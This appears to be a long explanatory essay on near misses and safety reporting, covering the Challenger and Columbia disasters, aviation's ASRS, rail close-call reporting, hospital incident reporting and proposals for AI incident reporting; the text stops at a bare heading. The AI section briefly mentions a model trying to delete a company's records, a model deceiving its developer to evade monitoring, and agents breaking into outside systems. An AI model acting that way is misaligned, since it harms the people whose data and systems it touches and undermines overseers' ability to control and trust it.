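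The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The original design was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. Erosion on later flights fell within what they had come to expect.

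The damage got worse in 1985. In January, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found that hot gas had blown past a primary ring. On a flight in April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed altogether and the gas began to erode the backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the joint, and a manager waived it for each later flight.

These events resemble the scorched barrier in the table. The rings held, but they were damaged in a way that strong seals would not have been. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is no reassurance about the next. He also objected to the claim that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three, because the designers had not meant it to erode at all.

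On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the joint temperature on the cold flight of January 1985. NASA managers challenged the advice. The engineers had seen damage on a warm flight as well as on the cold one, so their data seemed to show no clear effect of temperature.

This comparison left out the flights with no damage, which nobody had thought of as evidence about the rings. When the commission later included them, it found heat damage to the rings on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66 degrees or warmer, and on all 4 of the flights at 63 degrees or colder. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation that night. NASA launched the next morning at 36 degrees, a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

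### Vaughan's explanation and Perrow's objection

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that made "normalization of deviance" a common term in safety research. In her account, the people responsible for the joint repeated the same sequence over several years. They saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Each safe return supported the decision to accept the damage and made slightly greater damage easier to accept the next time. Vaughan did not think managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

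NASA had procedures for noticing and reviewing O-ring damage, and in Vaughan's account people largely followed them. The problem was formally reviewed and documented. But reviewers gradually changed the standard they used to judge new damage, through steps that didn't look reckless to the people who took them. They began by asking whether the joint worked as designed and ended by asking whether the latest erosion was within their experience.

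The main criticism is that this account gives too little weight to power. Charles Perrow, in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. In his view, an explanation has to account for why people with more authority overruled the engineers who opposed the launch. There is strong evidence for this view. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned his superiors in July 1985 that they could lose a flight if they did not deal with the joint. On the night before the launch, a senior Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which would have been unnecessary if they had fully accepted the damage as normal.

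Perrow's objection is strongest about the final night, but it explains less about the preceding years, when Thiokol's own engineers helped to justify flying with eroded rings. This history weakened their position when they changed their minds, because NASA could ask why a joint they had accepted so often was suddenly unacceptable. Authority explains why the engineers lost the argument, but normalization helps to explain why their case was so weak.

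Dillon-Merrill calls for research on which interpretation prevails in a group when some members have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones. At the Thiokol conference, several engineers believed a seal had almost failed in the cold launch of 1985, while the managers who could approve the flight believed it had worked. This is a single case, but it suggests that rank may matter more than evidence.

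### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, but then went through a similar process with the insulating foam on the shuttle's large external fuel tank. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, but it did. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches before Columbia's last one, and that the shuttle avoided disaster by luck each time. Foam loss of any size was far more common, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found it on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which it had usable images.

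Technicians repaired the damaged heat tiles after each landing, and NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew. In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the tank during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and dented one of the boosters. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it formally, and they cleared the next shuttle to fly. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit the leading edge of Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

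The foam strikes were weaker evidence of safety than the O-ring erosion had been. An O-ring is designed to seal, so a flight on which it holds tests whether it can do its job. No one had designed the wing to withstand heavy debris, and the earlier flights survived largely because of the size of the pieces and where they hit. Those flights belong in the table row where the hazard misses by luck. Each strike should have raised NASA's estimate of how often foam came off, but should have added almost nothing to its confidence in the wing.

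The board, for which Vaughan worked as a researcher, compared the two accidents at length. It also gave weight to the pressures that Perrow had emphasized. As BYU News quotes it, "NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out." NASA's engineers in 2003 had the example of Challenger, and many had read about it, but they still did not see foam as the same kind of problem. They had learned that O-rings were dangerous, when the more useful lesson was that a departure from the design still counts as one even if it causes no harm.

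### Helping people recognize near misses

Two features of an organization appear to help people tell a near miss from a success. Dillon and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, analyzed anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions over about two decades from 1989. People reported near misses at higher rates when the agency had a stronger safety climate, meaning that its leaders emphasized safety relative to other goals such as efficiency, and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor had its own effect, and the two also interacted.

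The reports alone can't show why this happened. Engineers may have recognized more near misses, or they may have recognized the same number and felt safer reporting them. Follow-up laboratory experiments help separate these explanations, because participants risk nothing by speaking up. Safety climate and high stakes each made participants more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success, so at least part of the effect is on what people notice. The researchers propose that a safety climate makes observers pay attention to the process behind an outcome that looks successful.

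Short, inexpensive messages can also lead people to examine near misses more critically. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tested messages about accountability, the significance of the project and avoiding risk, and found this effect in both MBA students and NASA managers.

An organization could also change how its staff describe near misses. A report on a foam strike could state what would have happened if the piece had hit the wing, so that readers see the event as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon-Merrill recommends something like this for people who have had resilient near misses, since facts about probability may not move them to act. But the calculation with the barrier shows that alarm is sometimes the wrong response. A reviewer should also record whether a safeguard or luck stopped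 the hazard, whether the safeguard was damaged, and whether such hazards are occurring more often than expected. Otherwise the reports may raise false alarms, which staff will learn to ignore.

The evidence for these remedies is about recognizing near misses, and none of the studies shows that better recognition led to fewer accidents. The evidence also applies only indirectly to Columbia. BYU News notes that the shuttle launched when near-miss reporting at NASA was low, but the reports came from unmanned missions, where engineers worked on different hardware and had no crew to protect.

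A message is also easier to believe in an experiment than at work, where employees weigh it against everything else their manager does. Madsen, who co-wrote the 2016 study, told BYU News that leaders must back up what they say about safety because employees are good at detecting what managers really value. A project manager who asks staff to look for near misses, and then resents the two-day delay when someone finds one, shows them that the schedule matters more.

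## Getting small failures reported

Someone who recognizes a near miss can warn others who face the same danger, but only if there is a way to reach them. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

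United had told its own pilots about the first event, but the warning never reached the TWA crew. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that the crash led to, gives a slightly different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the pilots' association AOPA. She recalls that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

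### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975. By Connell's account, it had received no reports after six months. Pilots who reported their mistakes were admitting them to an agency that could fine them or suspend their certificates. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA itself received the reports.

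The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no regulatory or enforcement authority over aviation, to collect the reports. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, NASA had its own reason to agree, since it expected the reports to help its research on human performance. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

### One report from filing to alert

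Suppose an airline captain misreads a clearance, descends 1,000 feet too low, and climbs back when the first officer notices. Nobody is hurt. The captain, the first officer, the controller, or anyone else who saw the event can report it to NASA on a paper or online form. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of them, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, and controllers 266.

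According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They look for hazards that need immediate action and combine reports from different people about the same event. An analyst may phone the captain to clarify something. NASA then date-stamps the strip at the top of the form, which has the captain's name and address, and sends it back without keeping a copy. The analysts also remove anything else that could identify the people involved, so the public database gives the location of many incidents as "Airport ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

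From then on, only the captain can prove that the report exists. This matters if the FAA learns about the descent in some other way, for instance from the controller. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular that sets out the rules, the agency may not use the NASA report against the captain, but it may act on what it learned elsewhere. It can still find that the captain broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the captain's certificate if the captain meets four conditions:

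- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the captain is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the captain in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The captain can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof for the last condition.

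If the captain had hit a ridge and survived, he or she would have had no protection for the same misreading. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA with names attached, and it sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. This makes little sense as a judgment of the captain, whose decision was the same either way, but more sense as a way of getting information. Investigators will hear about a crash whether or not the pilot confesses, but they may never hear about a near miss unless someone reports it.

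Immunity is not the only reason people file. About 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with a broken rule, according to AOPA.

If the analysts think the clearance was confusing and could mislead another crew, they can alert whoever has the power to change it, though NASA can't order a change. In 2023 ASRS sent an alert about two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and an FAA office replied that it would correct them. In another case, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. ASRS issued an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

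ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began. It now generally receives more than 10,000, and its total has passed 2.3 million. It has issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA uses the other reports for research, a monthly newsletter and the online database. But when Connell retired in 2018, only about 7 percent of reports reached the database, and she said funding had been flat since 1997. Getting people to send reports may therefore be easier than funding staff to read them.

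NASA says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

### The railways copy the system

US railroads had a worse history to overcome. *Evaluations of Demonstration Pilots Produce Change* (Ranney, Zuschlag and colleagues, 2013) describes how many early railroad managers came from the military and relied on punishment to keep order. A 1908 federal law then made injured workers' compensation depend on legal proceedings about who was at fault. Neither workers nor managers had much reason to discuss mistakes openly.

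The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, tried to change this with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS. "Close call" is the railroad term for a near miss, though the program also accepts reports of unsafe conditions. *Confidential Close Call Reporting in the Railroad Industry* (Morell, Hanssen and colleagues, 2006), a review written before the trials began, gave three reasons for skepticism. Someone close to the event, and perhaps responsible for it, had to be willing to report it, analysts needed sensitive information to explain it, and the railroad then had to spend money and change its procedures.

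A railroad worker sends the report to a neutral third party, originally the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA, which interviews the worker and removes the names. A peer review team at the worker's own railroad, with members from the unions, management and the regulator, then looks for causes and recommends changes. For example, train crews often went too fast where several temporary speed limits followed one another closely, so a team recommended that they keep to the lowest limit throughout.

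C3RS has a local team responsible for finding a remedy, which ASRS lacks. But workers can use C3RS only if their railroad has joined, while a pilot can report to ASRS whether or not the airline approves.

### Did C3RS make railroads safer?

Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed the program for 12 years at four pilot sites. Union Pacific started in 2007, Canadian Pacific in 2008, New Jersey Transit in 2009 and Amtrak in 2010.

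| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Derailments | Fell at three of the four sites |
| Derailments caused by human factors, site 1 | 41 percent fewer |
| Derailments, site 2 | 30 percent fewer when workers used the program heavily |
| Injuries to transportation staff, site 2 | 18 percent fewer when workers used the program heavily |
| Discipline hearings | Fell at two sites |
| Safety culture | Improved at all four sites |

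The derailment figures are the most useful because derailments are hard to hide, so the number doesn't depend much on whether workers feel safe reporting them. At one site, the evaluators compared the period before the first corrective action with the years after it, adjusting for the number of cars moved. This comparison can't separate the effect of C3RS from other changes on the railroad in the same years. At site 2, workers may have used the program most when local managers were paying more attention to safety in general, and that attention could have reduced derailments by itself.

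The fall in discipline is harder to interpret. In interviews reported in the 2013 article, people who knew one of the sites estimated that disciplinary cases had fallen by about 90 percent, but this figure did not come from the railroad's records. C3RS also protects workers from discipline over events they report, so disciplinary cases would fall somewhat even if nobody worked more safely. The decline is still a benefit, because workers who see colleagues report without punishment have more reason to report events themselves.

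*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) later found problems in each part of the process, including reports with too little detail, long delays in processing them, and review teams that struggled to analyze events. Confidentiality was also a weakness at smaller railroads, presumably because colleagues can guess who was driving a particular train. Only 15.5 percent of the corrective actions were engineering changes, while 43.5 percent were administrative or organizational.

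The largest problem is that most railroads never joined. The congressional watchdog GAO counted 23 participants in August 2022, out of about 800 US railroads. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific had left after the trials. *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, an opinion article in the railroad magazine *Trains*, says they left because they could not discipline workers who reported close calls.

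In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals. The next month, the large freight railroads promised to join C3RS. Two and a half years after the derailment, CBS News reported that none had fully done so, although Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started partial trials. The companies complained that the program was cumbersome and no better than their internal systems. CBS also cited studies that found the program reduced accidents by about 20 percent, but railroads that volunteer for such a program may already take safety more seriously than those that refuse.

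The Federal Railroad Administration is still trying to persuade the large freight railroads to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The agency's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a 12-month trial at three terminals of one large freight railroad. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would require all the large freight railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

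### Why more reports can be good news

The C3RS evaluators also found that reports of excessive speed fell by 48 percent at one site. Crews may have obeyed the limits more often after the corrective action, or they may have grown tired of reporting. The number of reports alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it depends both on how many events occur and on what share of them people report:

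reports = events × share reported

If one hospital ward makes 50 errors a month and reports 60 percent of them, it files 30 reports. If another makes 100 errors and reports 10 percent, it files 10. A hospital director who ranks wards by their reports will blame the first ward, even though it makes half as many errors.

Edmondson found evidence of this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led units with good teamwork to make fewer errors. But detected error rates, which differed about tenfold between units, were higher in units whose staff rated their leadership more highly. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff could talk about mistakes. The ranking closely matched the detected error rates. Edmondson concluded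 that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than making more of them.

The study had a small sample of eight units and no way to count undetected errors. The openness ranking matters because it may explain the surprising result, and the person who made it had not seen that result. If Edmondson is right, a new manager who makes staff less afraid should expect reported errors to rise at first. A manager who promises to halve reported errors can easily do so by making staff afraid to report them.

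NASA interprets its own figures the same way. When ASRS received about 11 percent more reports in 2023 than in 2022, NASA called the increase a positive sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA may well be right, but reports would also rise if flying became more dangerous. Telling the two explanations apart requires an estimate of the number of events that doesn't rely on the reports.

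### How much goes unreported

Some reporting systems capture nearly all incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database. These collisions are easy to recognize, and pilots aren't blamed for them. More than ten systems also feed the database, so a collision that one person fails to report may still reach it through someone else.

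Hospitals do much worse. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, reviewers identified harm in the medical records of Medicare patients and then checked whether the hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded it. Staff had reported only about 14 percent of the events.

Staff were probably not hiding most of the events they left unreported. Hospital administrators thought that staff had not considered about six in ten of all the events reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The estimate covers harm from medical care, including harm that no error caused, so it is not quite an estimate of unreported errors. It also leaves out near misses. Hospitals probably miss an even larger share of these, because they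 leave less trace in a patient's record and give staff less reason to think that anything reportable has happened.

Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified, and of what might follow, is a main reason individuals don't report, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Confidentiality may help these physicians, but it won't help a nurse who doesn't realize that a harmless mix-up counts as an incident. Hospitals also have to act on the reports, and staff often just work around problems they already know about.

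### Proposals for AI

AI has no equivalent of ASRS. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed one in 2023. He pointed out that information about AI incidents came mainly from media reports of harm that had already happened. If developers and the organizations that deploy AI also shared near misses, others could learn how someone had prevented a serious incident. He recommended aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach.

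To examine how such a system might work, Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They identified seven choices that a system's designers have to make. ASRS shows what each choice involves.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable for harm | Learning |
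| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties or governments | Anyone involved in aviation reports to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
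| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database |

A "hazard" here is a dangerous condition in a system, such as a model's tendency to delete files when it can't finish a task. It becomes a "situation" when someone gives the model access to real files. If the model then tries to delete a company's records and a backup saves them, the event is a near miss.

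The choices depend on one another. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs to know their names and compel them to report, while a system for learning works better if reporters have nothing to fear. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. They also argue that mandatory reporting can't supply enough information for learning, because it usually applies to severe harm, which is rare. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none.

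Mandatory reporting has advantages too. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. They also show how companies exploit vague rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the encryption key. A rule that requires AI developers to report "near misses" without defining them would invite similar evasion.

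Wei and Heim are unsure whether ASRS would suit AI. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Aviation incidents stay within one industry, while a general-purpose model can cause incidents in banks, schools and hospitals. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist at AI companies. A regulator that cooperates closely with developers may also come to serve their interests.

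Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies on submissions from the public, and most of its leading contributors come from civil society. They can find a lawsuit or a news story about a chatbot, but they can't see when a company's monitoring system stops a dangerous action just in time.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues against making companies report every near miss. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants mandatory reports to governments to cover clearly defined incidents above a severity threshold. It considers voluntary sharing better for near misses and precursors, meaning events that complete part of a known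 path to an accident. It warns that if the mandatory rules are too broad, regulators will receive too many useless reports, and companies will share less because anything they say could trigger a legal duty.

This argument has some support from other industries. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and ASRS would probably collapse if pilots thought a report could be used against them. But the Forum's members are the companies that broader rules would bind, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

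"Voluntary" also means different things in the two transport systems. An individual can choose to report to ASRS and the employer can't prevent it, whereas C3RS requires the company to join first, and most haven't. The Forum's arrangement is closer to C3RS. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures. The agreement doesn't give engineers at member companies an independent channel for reporting a near miss that managers would prefer to forget.

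An AI version of ASRS would have to offer such an engineer something like the pilot's waiver. This would be harder than in aviation, because the engineer mainly fears punishment by the employer, not a regulator. A developer would have to promise not to punish staff who report to an outside body, and it might reasonably worry that reports would reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse its models. ASRS analysts can hide a pilot's identity by changing the airport to "ZZZ", but a detailed account of an unusual model failure may be enough to identify the developer.

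### What the law requires in late 2026

Most legal duties on AI developers begin only after harm has occurred. Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since added one, which covers one kind of event even if it causes no harm.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | What a company must report |
|---|---|---|
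| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, defined by harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incidents, defined by harm |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Illegal content |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Three kinds of harm, and one kind of deception by a model |
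| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents |

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A near miss leads to none of these, so developers don't have to report it as a serious incident. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the new dates for the high-risk rules. China's rules require companies to give users a way to report problems, but the companies' own duty to notify the government concerns content, whether or not it harms anyone.

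SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury caused by the theft or alteration of a model, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from the kind of catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

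The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, so this provision covers some near misses. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

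These conditions exclude many events from which other developers could learn. If an AI agent breaks into an outside company's systems without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, as agents did in some of the incidents of 2026, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report. It probably doesn't require one either when a safeguard fails and an employee happens to notice in time. New York's law will add another set of duties on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Until then, developers decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about most of their near misses.

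## Repairing causes instead of working around them

Even when staff notice and report a near miss, the organization may still learn nothing from it because nobody removes the cause. Research on hospitals distinguishes two responses to a problem. In first-order problem solving, people work around the problem so that work can continue. In second-order problem solving, they also act on its cause so that the problem is less likely to come back.

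Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, analyzed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The nurses ran into 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 166 were problems, where a nurse could not do a task as planned because something was missing or in the way. Typical examples were late medications, broken equipment and incomplete orders. The other 28 were errors, such as forgetting to give a patient any medication for a whole shift.

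Nurses used only first-order problem solving for 93 percent of the problems. They got what they needed, returned to the patient, and neither told anyone nor looked for the cause. Their responses to the other 7 percent counted as second-order problem solving under a lenient definition that required only drawing someone's attention to the problem. The hospitals may therefore have removed the causes of fewer than 7 percent of the problems.

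The sample was small, and about a third of the observation took place in one 47-bed hospital. But Tucker and Edmondson chose the other eight hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, and the pattern varied little between sites, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain it.

### How a good workaround hides a problem

One night, a nurse on an oncology ward ran out of clean linen. She walked to another unit and took some, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. The trip took a few minutes and cost almost nothing. At other hospitals, nurses said they often had missing supplies delivered by taxi.

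The nurse served her patients well, but the people who stocked the ward couldn't tell that it had run out, because a night when a nurse borrows linen looks the same to them as a night when there is enough. They have no reason to deliver more, so the ward is likely to run out again. The unit she borrowed from now has less linen than its staff expect, and they may have to go looking for some too. The better nurses are at finding linen, the longer the shortage can continue without anyone else noticing.

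The same thing happens with more dangerous problems. Hospital kitchens have sometimes sent regular meals to diabetic patients. A nurse who replaces the wrong tray prevents harm, but unless she tells the kitchen, the next patient depends on another nurse noticing the mistake. Hewitt, Chreim and colleagues (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, found that health care staff generally don't make reporting a priority once they have fixed a safety problem. Many near misses will look fixed to the person who caught them, so they may go unreported.

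Second-order problem solving can be as simple as a phone call. An intensive care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the oncology floor and left him in his specialized bed, which intensive care needed back. The oncology nurse returned the bed and also called the intensive care manager to explain what had happened, so that the manager could tell the staff. The nurse began by saying "I don't want to get anyone in trouble", which suggests that such calls were unusual.

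Workarounds took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift. Tucker and Edmondson, assuming a slightly higher share of the shift, estimated that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time. But an individual nurse may have little reason to fix a cause. If fetching linen takes five minutes a night, and persuading the supply department to change its deliveries would take two hours, the ward would recover the time in 24 nights. A nurse who works three nights a week would need eight weeks to recover it herself, and she would have to take the two hours from her patients or her own free time.

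### Why capable nurses leave causes in place

Most of the problems were simple, and the nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers watched for a full shift stayed an average of 45 unpaid minutes afterward. Tucker and Edmondson attribute the nurses' workarounds to three features of hospitals that people usually consider strengths.

One is individual vigilance. Hospitals encourage nurses to take personal responsibility for problems as they arise, and 70 percent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone. Asking for help could make them look incompetent. When they did need help, they often asked people they knew well instead of the people best able to correct the problem. Most of the nurses also found overcoming obstacles by themselves satisfying.

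The pressure to be efficient also discourages nurses from repairing causes. Hospitals can't easily afford spare nursing staff, so nurses have barely enough time for their patients and none for investigating the supply chain. Workarounds take up even more of their time and tire them, and exhausted nurses are even less likely to look for a problem's cause.

The last feature is empowerment, meaning that wards run without a manager close at hand. About 91 percent of the problems involved a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse, often from another department. A nurse has little influence over departments such as the laundry or the pharmacy, and a manager has more authority to deal with them.

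Independence may not be harmful in itself. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which hospital residents (doctors in training) reduced their errors more when they had more freedom to plan their own work, which gave them time to reflect and change how they worked. The nurses had to solve problems independently but did not have this time.

Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift on the ward, help staff find the causes of problems, and make it safe to talk about mistakes, partly by admitting their own. Managers also have to act on what they hear. One nurse said her colleagues had stopped suggesting changes because nobody seemed to listen. The researchers argue that hospitals should value a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem but also tells the manager and the supply department about it.

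The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The researchers saw that managers heard about more problems when they were physically present, but didn't test whether their recommendations reduced failures. The $256,000 is also the cost of all workarounds, so a hospital would save that much only if it eliminated every failure behind them. Edmondson (2004), in *Learning from failure in health care*, still considered systematic learning from small mistakes and problems rare in health care organizations.

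### Does incident reporting improve hospital care?

A reporting system should help with this, since it takes problems from the ward to people with more authority. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) systematically reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in health care. They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that patients did better or that hospitals changed the management conditions behind the errors.

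After years of large-scale reporting, the lack of clear benefits is a reason to ask what hospitals do with the reports. It doesn't prove that reporting is useless, because its effect on patients is hard to measure from the reports alone.

In *The problem with incident reporting*, the psychologist Carl Macrae argues that health care copied how aviation collects reports but not how it investigates them. Airlines and national agencies had been investigating serious accidents and incidents for decades before they built reporting systems, so they had people who knew what to do with a report. Hospitals mostly built databases, which Macrae compares to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989. Searching those cabinets for trends would have taken a huge staff.

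About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to England's national system were falls. A hospital learns little from another report of a common kind of fall, and Macrae suggests counting such falls in other ways. He also argues that more reports are not always better. If staff keep reporting the same kind of event, their organization is bad at learning from incidents, even though its staff are good at reporting them.

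In his view, a report only needs to be good enough to start an investigation. If a patient receives medication meant for someone else, that fact alone justifies an investigation. Asking for many more details discourages people from reporting, and the first details are often wrong.

Some researchers think the databases are more useful than this. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae by Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, says that they have analyzed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for finding lessons in them. They agree that simply collecting more reports is not the answer. Macrae accepted that such analysis can help to set priorities, but he thought the focus on data still distracted health care from the work of improvement. Analysis and improvement work can complement each other. If a confusing drug label causes one mistake in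 each of 50 clinics, no clinic is likely to see the pattern. An analyst with all the reports might see it, but someone still has to get the label changed.

Macrae also wants health care to assign investigations the way aviation does. Airlines typically have an independent safety team that reports to the board, so line managers can't filter out bad news. Managers also have to account for the improvements they make after an investigation. A separate national agency investigates the most serious events. After a parliamentary inquiry that Macrae advised, England created a similar agency for health care, which began work in 2017.

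### How airline investigators choose what to pursue

Macrae's account of aviation comes from fieldwork at five large airlines and two air safety agencies in Britain and Australia. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, explains that the investigators had a difficult job because some near misses are hard to detect. An air traffic controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may come close to causing a collision without realizing it or leaving any trace. By contrast, anyone could recognize the danger in 1989, when the pilots of a Boeing 747 misjudged their landing in fog near Heathrow and cleared a hotel by a few feet.

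If investigators rank problems by how often people report them, they will miss hazards that nobody has recognized yet. According to Macrae, investigators worry about receiving too many reports, because routine ones can make an important one hard to notice. He recommends using reports to look for the most serious, unusual or unexpected events. An investigator might therefore pass over the fortieth report of a familiar problem and pursue a single report of two similar call signs, because nobody had thought of them as a hazard.

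Investigators then draw attention to the problem they have chosen. If an airline warns its crews about similar call signs, more crews will notice and report them, which gives investigators more cases to examine. The warning also biases the count of reports, but Macrae accepts this because the reports can still be very useful for learning.

This method relies on judgment, so investigators can choose the wrong signals. Downer notes that Macrae offers few easy answers and that each of the investigators' practices has limits. The fieldwork shows how experienced investigators work, but it doesn't measure how many accidents they prevented.

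### The collision near Reagan National Airport

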